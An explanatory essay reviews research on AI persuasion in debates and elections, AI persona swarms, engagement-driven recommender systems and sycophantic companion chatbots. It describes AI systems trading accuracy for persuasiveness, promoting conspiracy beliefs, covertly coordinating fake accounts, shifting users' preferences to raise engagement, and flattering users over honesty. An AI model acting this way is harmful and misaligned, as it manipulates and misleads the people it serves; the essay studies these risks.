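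The researchers then let 43 of the debaters spend eight hours studying the chatbot that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance. The chatbot normally sent 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37.

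The chatbots were better than champion debaters mainly because they could deliver far more material in the same conversation. Their advantage did not depend on a hidden weakness in human minds, so the result is less alarming than "superhuman persuasion" suggests. The human persuaders also faced disadvantages they might not have elsewhere, since they could not paste in prepared text and were typing to strangers rather than talking to friends or colleagues who trusted them. However, nobody deploying a chatbot has a reason to slow it down, so chatbots would probably keep their speed advantage outside the experiment.

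### Elections

Opinions about rail fares or planning law may be easier to shift than a choice of president. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues randomly matched 2,306 citizens with a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2–3 points after three rounds of messages. The chatbots won over opponents more than they strengthened existing support.

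Chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris, but moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to ten, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift also reached double figures. One explanation is that Americans had heard about Trump for nearly a decade and had mostly made up their minds, while few people had a settled view on psychedelics. If so, chatbots are most persuasive on topics people know and care least about, and views tied to political identity will be the hardest to change.

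Even 2–3 points is large for politics. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people can change how they rate a candidate without changing their vote.

### More persuasive, less accurate

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the chatbots' 466,769 claims as accurate. But accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model also lowered accuracy, though by only about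 2 points.

The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. Chatbots with this combination made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across the experiments. A listener would therefore hear about 15 accurate claims instead of five, and between six and seven inaccurate ones instead of one, and might come away believing more of both.

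The falsehoods don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Having more inaccurate claims also didn't increase persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 studies, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that it's "not like lies are more compelling than truth". The falsehoods more likely appear because a chatbot told to keep producing facts eventually runs short of good ones.

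So developers could reduce the problem without giving up much persuasive power by checking claims before the chatbot makes them. The trade-off also isn't fixed. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. But listeners' reactions give developers little reason to check claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether the listener felt lied to (0.05), and people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

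The errors may also be split unevenly between political sides. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information the models contain.

### Whether truth has an advantage

If true positions are easier to defend, persuasive AI could improve collective reasoning, because the correct side would win more often once everyone had a good advocate. In 2020, Kokotajlo thought this was possible but unlikely, since two decades of internet use had not had that effect. He thought it might still happen in some areas if people set the rules of debate well.

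The early evidence was encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A chatbot then responded to their reasons with evidence. Average belief in the theory fell by about a fifth and stayed down for two months, although many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs meet emotional needs and resist argument.

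Later work suggests that chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs through the evidence they present, rather than through any special trust in machines. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the method still works when people think they are talking to a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded that chatbots weaken health-related conspiracy beliefs despite being recognisable as AI.

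But the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. GPT-4o raised belief when told to argue for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Encouragingly, a second conversation could undo the increase in belief, and GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when its instructions required it to use only accurate information.

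How sure people are to begin with may explain much of the difference. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) combined four experiments, with 677 disagreements between a person and a language model, and compared models arguing for correct and wrong answers. Those arguing for correct answers had an advantage of about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. This analysis was exploratory, but it makes sense that people who know something about a subject can tell when an argument is bad more easily than people with no view of their own to test it against.

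Some of truth's 17-point advantage may come from the models rather than the listeners, because present-day models that had to defend a wrong answer were much more likely to concede. If so, a developer who wanted a more stubborn advocate could probably reduce the advantage by training models not to concede.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues from such results that if AI can make false views as convincing as true ones, being convinced by an argument no longer gives someone a reason to believe its conclusion. It normally does, because people tend to find the flaws in bad arguments when they examine them. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that it convinces unsure people 80% of the time when it is right and 79% when it is wrong. Someone who finds it convincing should then raise their confidence only from 50% to 80/159, or about 50.3%. People who understood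 this might stop listening to good arguments too, which would make their society hard to mislead but also slow to correct its mistakes.

### From the laboratory to society

Experiments measure persuasion among people who have just talked with a chatbot. Estimating the effect on a population means multiplying the measured effect by the share of people who have such conversations and by the share of the effect that lasts. If a campaign reached a tenth of voters and moved them by three points, and a third of that effect lasted until election day, average opinion would shift by a tenth of a point. Opposing campaigns would cancel some of that shift.

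**Attention.** The experiments paid people to take part, and few voters would choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content generally varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. An assistant with a slight slant could therefore have more influence than a very persuasive campaign bot that few people used. Equal access to the assistant would not make that influence equal, because its developer would decide which positions it defended. Ordinary assistants can also affect opinions without arguing, by flattering users or suggesting what to write.

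**Competing messages.** Lin and colleagues' chatbots could push people towards either candidate, so two campaigns with equally good chatbots might roughly cancel each other out. A campaign with much better chatbots would have an advantage, and small charities that could never afford professional persuaders might also gain one. Listeners can also resist. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a survey experiment in the US and the UK, people imagined a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them about an issue they cared about. They responded less favourably both to the use of AI and to attempts to persuade them.

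Messages that people say they dislike may still persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect, but a reputation for bias does. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, instructed not to invent evidence, tried to correct people's economic misconceptions. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Such distrust is a defence against propaganda, but in the experiment it helped people keep their misconceptions. The leaders of a movement could also easily keep members from listening to chatbots by calling the chatbots biased, which is close to what Barnes feared. They would have a reason to do so, because chatbots are especially good at converting opponents.

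**Decay.** After one month, people in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues retained 36–42% of the effect, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments against experts. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 participants about the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero.

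If the effect had kept shrinking at the first month's rate, less than 0.02% of it would have remained after ten months. About 14% remained, so a small part of the change seems more durable. However, this comparison is between different studies and different models, and the 1.9 points could plausibly be as little as 0.4 or as much as 3.3. The effects of the conspiracy dialogues faded less than those of any of the political ones, perhaps because people hear new arguments about immigration every week but rarely hear a new case for their old conspiracy theory. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, which matters most for a delay of several years.

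**Attitudes and values.** The chatbots persuaded people mainly with factual claims, so these experiments are better evidence about collective reasoning than about values. Someone who changes their mind about a housing policy after reading 37 factual claims probably has new beliefs about the policy but still cares about the same things. Barnes notes that people sometimes profess a belief to show which group they belong to, and that such beliefs may be easier to change but affect behavior less. Party loyalties also change slowly. According to a figure she cites, about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

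The Hong Kong experiment described earlier is a partial exception. It changed moral judgements, and the change had not faded after two weeks. But the experiment was far smaller than the political ones, and two weeks is too short to compare with ten months.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory in 2026

The best evidence that chatbots can affect behaviour comes from an experiment with real money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with a chatbot or a professional canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the chatbot by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.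 Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than changing a vote or making a monthly donation.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite 2026 reports that campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to exchange text messages with voters. They also note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts and that people call on chatbots during public political arguments. This evidence does not measure how many people changed their opinions. A campaign's own figures would not either, unless it had chosen at random which voters to contact, because the people who reply to a chatbot may differ from those who ignore it.

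In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan describe a covert operation linked to China that used AI to write divisive posts from both the left and the right. They think the main risk may come from the scale and coordination of AI content, even if each message is only modestly persuasive.

### Coordinated AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, remember past interactions, work towards a shared goal with little human supervision and adapt to how people respond. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post the same text at the same time, which made them fairly easy to spot. Accounts in a swarm could each write differently and take part in a community for months before trying to influence it.

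A swarm could shift opinion without winning any arguments. People judge what is normal or reasonable partly by what others around them seem to think, so hundreds of apparently independent accounts could make a fringe view look popular. In terms of the averaging formula given earlier, the accounts' errors are perfectly correlated, so a reader who counts 100 accounts as 100 pieces of evidence has seen only one. The experiments on single chatbots don't test this, and several of the limits on persuasion described above would be weaker for a swarm. People can't discount a chatbot's claims if they think it is a neighbour, and a swarm that stayed active could renew an effect before it faded.

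Schroeder and colleagues describe further harms. Swarms could drive journalists or politicians out of public life by harassing them. They could also fill the web with invented material that later models learn from. A network of pro-Kremlin sites called Pravda already appears to publish mainly for the software that collects training data. Exposing a swarm might even help the attacker, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may start to distrust real ones.

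The paper acknowledges that much of this is a forecast, and its own historical example partly supports the sceptics. During Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Most propaganda reaches few people, and those it reaches often agree with it already. A swarm would also struggle to get attention, and it would face platforms that can demand proof of identity and users who are growing more suspicious. Barnes wrote in 2021 that past worries about epistemic decline had mostly been wrong.

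Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian operation depended on human labour, which limited how much it could produce and how quickly it could adapt. The distinction is fair, but cheaper production doesn't by itself attract readers. The argument for concern depends on AI accounts being accepted by communities that ignored earlier propaganda, which is possible but has not been shown.

A training pause would not remove the risk, because anyone can download capable models and keep using them. A pause might make swarms easier to detect, since the models behind them would change less. Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for suspicious coordination, with public audits. Platforms have mixed motives for doing this. Fake accounts raise the activity figures that platforms show to advertisers, but too many of them drive real users away.

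## Recommender systems

Recommender systems influence people's views by changing which arguments they come across, whereas chatbots argue with them directly. Many people have used recommenders for more than a decade, much longer than they have used chatbots. A delay would prolong this familiar influence, unless the recommenders changed.

### How a platform ranks a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed. The system collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. According to X's description of the code, a model based on Grok, xAI's language model, then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways. An online guide, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts sixty predictions, including whether the user will reply, whether they will block the author and how many seconds they will spend looking at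 the post. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

Suppose Marta, the vegetarian from the earlier example, opens X. The candidates include a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's post mocking vegetarians. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a repost has a weight of 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 13.5 |
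|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Mocking post | 4% | 2% | 2% | 0.060 | 0.310 |

The photo ranks above the other post until someone at the company raises the weight on replies past about 5.3. Changing that one number reverses the order, even though Marta and the predictions stay the same.

In 2023, Twitter published ranking weights that made a reply worth 27 reposts, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. It later revised the figure to 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The formula counted a furious reply as much as a friendly one. It did give a high weight to signs that a user would reject a post, such as clicking "not interested", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter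 showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. The same piece adds that platforms change their weights often, so someone who has used the same site for ten years has probably lived with many different rankings.

The platform also records what Marta does and trains the model on it. If she replies to the mocking post, the model will predict more replies to similar posts, and the feed will show her more of those posts. The record of her clicks doesn't show which tastes she already had and which ones the feed gave her.

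### How a recommender can gain by changing people

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a person's tastes at time *t* as a list of numbers, *uₜ*, and the item they choose as another, *xₜ*. Engagement is the dot product *uₜ* · *xₜ*, which is large when the item suits the person's tastes. A recommender can increase engagement by finding better items or by shifting the person's tastes towards ones that are easier to satisfy. The second method works if the platform has more content for the new tastes, or if the new tastes are stronger, since an obsessed viewer clicks more than a mildly interested one.

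A myopic recommender picks whatever will get the most engagement now. Other recommenders use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, to maximise engagement over a longer period. These can recommend items that get fewer clicks today but lead to more later, so their training directly rewards changing people's tastes in ways that increase engagement, even if no engineer intends it.

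*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the analysis to AI systems in general. In its model, the reward function, which scores the AI's actions, depends on the person's state of mind, *θ*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. If we leave out the state of the outside world, *R*(*a*; *θ*) is how someone in state *θ* would rate the action *a*. A recommender that maximises clicks over time is roughly maximising *R*(*a*₁; *θ*₁) + *R*(*a*₂; *θ*₂) + …, where the person rates each action in the state they are in at the time. Because the recommender's actions also affect the later states, it can raise this total by changing the person's state of mind.

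In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every further one at +100. If showing him other content scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories in all *H* rounds scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100(*H* − 2). This is positive when *H* is at least 3, so a system that plans over three or more rounds does best by converting Bob.

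Planning over shorter periods removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so recommending it increases a system's reward only if the system plans over a short period. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

One could instead rate everything by Bob's original state of mind, which is like judging by present values. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the highest-rated policy keeps him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Rating everything by his final state of mind has the same flaw as judging by later values. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them. The most cautious allows the AI to act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to its doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob, but in many cases it also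 rules out every other action.

The evidence that a recommender would act on such incentives comes from simulation. In the 2022 work, Carroll and colleagues created artificial users whose tastes drifted towards whatever the feed made convenient to like. The recommender that used reinforcement learning achieved an engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the myopic one, and moved users' tastes into one small region of the possible range. But judged by users' original tastes, the content it showed them was worth −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the myopic recommender. When the researchers also rewarded the system for suiting users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, the value by original tastes rose to 6.21, but engagement fell about 30%, to 5.28.

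The simulation doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms. The researchers chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive, partly by making users with certain tastes more predictable. Real people also have friends, jobs and other sources of information, which limit how much a feed can influence them. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much this kind of undesirable influence occurs in practice.

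### Switching the algorithm off and on

Experiments on real feeds can show whether ranking changes people, though not whether the system benefits from the change. Academics working with Meta ran several large ones on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. One replaced some users' ranked feeds with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change, according to *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Other experiments on Meta's platforms cut reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political adverts. They also found no effect on polarisation, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

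These experiments mostly took something away from people who were already used to ranked feeds. Gauthier and colleagues tested both turning the ranked feed off and turning it on. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and about three quarters of the American participants were using the ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the experiment.

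Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions to the right. About 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Some 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky, compared with 33%. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching did not detectably change party loyalty or affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other.

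Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved by only 0.017 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The group that started on the algorithmic feed was about three times as large as the group that started on the chronological feed, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. They recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one. News outlets accounted for 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the ranked feed, while political activists accounted for 22% and 27%. People who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. People who switched to the chronological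 feed did not change whom they followed, so they kept seeing much of what the algorithm had led them to.

This would also explain why leaving a platform can affect people when changing its feed does not, since leaving removes the followed accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 found a drop in net support for Trump that did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

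However, the evidence that switching off the algorithm fails to undo its effect is indirect. Nobody in the X experiment spent seven weeks on the algorithm and then switched back to the chronological feed. The people who switched the algorithm off had chosen it or accepted the default long before, and perhaps it had never changed their views. People who seek out a chronological feed may also differ from others, for example in wanting more control over what they read. The results held after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not measure every trait that might matter.

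Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched the algorithm on. So X's feed changed some users' views while increasing their activity, which fits the theory of induced preference shifts. But entertaining posts also became more common, and they alone may explain the extra activity. To confirm the theory, researchers would have to show that the change in people's views made them more active.

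### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and a browser extension moved them up or down the feed without removing any. According to Northeastern University, people who saw less of this content felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 0–100 scale, and those who saw more felt about two points cooler.

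The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether other designs could do this for longer and on more than one platform. Stray and colleagues chose three designs through a competition and added two of their own. They used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants received either their normal feeds or one of these five versions:

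- One version moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved insults and moral outrage down.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both sides to value, an idea related to the bridging algorithm behind Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact-checks.
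- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

Across all five versions, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other fell by about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The researchers' broader index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The version that also moved outrage down reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044. The estimates for the other three were also reductions, but none was statistically significant.

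On its own, the result is fairly fragile because Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes at the usual 5% threshold. If the outcomes were independent and the new feeds did nothing, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 40%. Agreement with earlier work makes chance a less likely explanation. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect equivalent to 2.1 points on the same scale, and an earlier experiment that had people subscribe to news from the other side found an effect of just under one point.

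People knew no more about the news, even when the feed added news. Their empathy for opponents, support for partisan violence and well-being did not detectably change either, although their general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes. This may be because the political posts they lost came from accounts they valued.

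A friendlier feed also changes people without their noticing, so it raises the same question as a harmful feed about how the change is made. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the ten-day experiment, told Northeastern University that participants basically could not notice the reordering. Those participants had agreed to take part in research. If a platform reduced hostility among all its users this way, the change would be easier to defend if the platform told them about it and let them choose another ranking.

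### Why the findings differ

The results differ partly because the researchers changed different things. A chronological feed removes the algorithm but leaves hostile posts from accounts people follow. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, which may be why their intervention affected polarisation and switching to a chronological feed did not.

Whether a study finds a political effect also depends on which outcome it measures. X's algorithm changed views on Ukraine but not feelings about the parties, so a study that measured only polarisation would have found no effect. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identity may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows.

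X is unusually political, and the lean of its algorithm in 2023 might not appear on another site or under another owner. The commercial effect of the same changes also varied by platform. The new feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. X could perhaps have made its feed less hostile without losing users' attention.

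Longer experiments have not found larger effects. The ten-day experiment found an effect of 2.1 points, and the six-month experiment found 1.5. The comparison is rough, because the feeds differed and the longer experiment covered several platforms. Stray and colleagues think they measured roughly the full effect, since industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. People may adjust how they use a site that quickly, but their deeper loyalties could take years to change.

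None of these experiments could measure the full effect of changing everyone's feed. An experiment that gives new feeds to scattered individuals measures how changing someone's own feed affects them, but a platform-wide change also affects them by changing everyone else's feed. For example, if politicians write angrier posts because anger attracts replies, both groups in the experiment are exposed to those politicians, so comparing the groups misses the effect of their anger.

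Stray and colleagues expect *b* to make their result larger, because less polarised users would share less polarising posts and people who post would have a reason to write more constructively. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, though most people use social media mainly on their phones. But people might learn to write posts that a classifier rates as compassionate and that are just as divisive, which would make the effect smaller. The null results from 2020 don't measure *b* either, so ranked feeds may have changed politics a great deal even if switching one person to a chronological feed changes almost nothing.

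### What recommenders add to a delay

For people who already use ranked feeds, two more years of similar feeds would probably change little. The feeds may already have had most of their effect on whom these people follow, and the longer experiments show no sign that attitudes keep shifting at their initial rate. American affective polarisation has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, as Stray and colleagues note, so the rise began well before social media. At that rate, all causes together would raise it by 1.2 points during a two-year delay, slightly less than the 1.5 points by which the new feeds reduced it.

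Ranked feeds could still affect new users, because the X experiment found its effects among people who were new to the algorithm. A ten-year delay would also bring in a generation that had never formed political views without ranked feeds, and no experiment has compared such people with others. Effects through *b* could also keep growing as journalists and politicians adapt to whatever gets attention.

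A larger risk during a short delay is that platforms change what they promote. A company can change a ranking weight overnight for all its users, and the 2023 results suggest that this can shift users' opinions on current issues without making them change party. Turning the algorithm off later might not reverse the shift. Such changes affect collective reasoning as well as values, especially if a feed replaces news reports with posts from activists.

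A training pause would not prevent such changes, since ranking doesn't need the newest models. The ranking system in the code X released in January 2026 used an architecture adapted from Grok-1, an early xAI language model, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Platforms could also use existing models to build better feeds. Piccardi and colleagues and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge both used language models to sort posts by meaning. A delay would give platforms time to adopt such methods, but it is less clear that they would, since the measured benefits are small and the effect on time spent varies by platform.

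### Feeds that generate their own posts

An ordinary recommender can show only what someone has already made. A generative feed would use AI to create posts, pictures or videos for each viewer. None of the experiments above tested one, but the theory of induced preference shifts gives some idea of what might change.

Generative feeds would weaken one incentive to change people's tastes. If Marta likes an obscure kind of folk music, an ordinary recommender may do better by moving her towards something more common, because it soon runs out of songs to offer. A generative feed could keep producing what she already likes. But the incentive to make her tastes stronger or more predictable would remain, and the system would have more ways to do it. It could draft many versions of a video and show the one with the highest predicted watch time, much as the persuasive chatbots described earlier chose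 among draft replies.

A generative feed could also make it easier to supply content that is less hostile. The designs in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to find posts that both Republicans and Democrats might value, whereas a generator could write such posts. But people would learn less about what their opponents think if AI had written the posts, and the posts could later become training data for other models.

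Outside researchers would have more trouble studying feeds in which every post is generated for one person. On X, they could compare what the ranked and chronological feeds showed the same person and see which accounts people followed afterwards. A generated feed has no chronological version to compare it with, and other users cannot point out mistakes in posts they never see. Researchers would need access to the generator, or to a large sample of its output, to find out whether it was changing people's tastes over the years of a delay.

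## AI companions and flattering chatbots

The chatbots in the earlier experiments had only a few minutes to change someone's mind, but an AI companion may talk with the same person every day for months. Services such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots that act as friends or partners, and many people use general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT in much the same way.

A company that runs a companion chatbot earns more if its users keep coming back. Unlike a campaign that uses a chatbot to promote a particular view, it usually has no stake in what they think about tax or immigration. Any change in their values is a side effect of making them want to return, as with recommenders that maximise engagement. People spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT, according to a figure in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot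 Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

People also become attached to chatbots, partly because fluent, sympathetic replies normally come from someone who understands the person they are talking to. Psychologists call this the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot whose users credited it with far more understanding than it had. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that knowing a chatbot is a program may not stop people from responding to it as if it had a mind.

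So far, a companion's manner seems to matter more for attachment than its memory of earlier conversations. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave some people a chatbot that remembered their previous chats and others one that did not. People clearly noticed the difference, but after four weeks memory had little effect on most outcomes.

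### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the cost of accuracy. It can arise during post-training without any developer wanting it:

1. People compare replies and pick the ones they prefer.
2. The developer trains a preference model, similar to the reward model described earlier, to predict which replies people will pick.
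3. The developer adjusts the chatbot to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, the preference model learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train chatbots on examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

Even a mild preference for flattery can have a large effect. Suppose Marta has shouted at her sister and asks a chatbot whether she overreacted. The chatbot could flatter her by saying her anger was understandable, or it could suggest that she apologise. Suppose also that people comparing the two replies pick the flattering one 60% of the time. In a common version of the last step of training, the developer also penalises the chatbot, with strength *β*, for departing from its earlier behaviour. Training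 then multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by (0.6/0.4)^(1/*β*). If the two replies were equally likely before this step, the chatbot will flatter Marta 60% of the time when *β* is 1. When *β* is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it will flatter her 98% of the time.

The timing of the ratings adds to the problem, because people usually judge a reply just after reading it, when warmth is most appealing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated friendly, relationship-seeking chatbots as more engaging than cold ones by 11 points out of 100 after the first conversation, but by only 4 points after the twentieth. They did not find the friendly ones more helpful at any stage. A developer who collects only first impressions will therefore make a chatbot friendlier than its regular users would want.

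Competition also pushes companies to make chatbots agreeable, because users who prefer agreement may leave a frank chatbot for a rival. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave 500 Americans three unlabelled chatbots to try: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. About 55% most wanted to continue with the one that agreed. These participants tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

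### Who confides in chatbots

Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults, 33% of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, mostly with general-purpose chatbots. The odds of such use fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 20-year-old had roughly twice the odds of a 60-year-old.

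Figures for chatbot use among young Americans depend heavily on the question asked. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which 12% of teenagers and over 20% of young adults turned to chatbots for personal support. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite others in which nearly a third of teenagers had serious conversations with AI instead of with people, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. Kirk and colleagues mention reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions. The higher figures may include many people who tried a chatbot only once or twice.

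Someone who is 16 in 2026 will be 26 after a ten-year delay, and might be working on transformative AI by then. According to Fortune, flattery may be particularly dangerous for young people, whose social norms are still developing. But the trials described below recruited adults, so their results may understate or overstate the effect on teenagers. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, for example, had an average age of 38.

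### Taking the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models with requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also picked 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community's verdict went against the poster, so the human rate of agreement was set at zero. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. Some readers would surely have done so too, but half is still a lot for cases with such a clear verdict.

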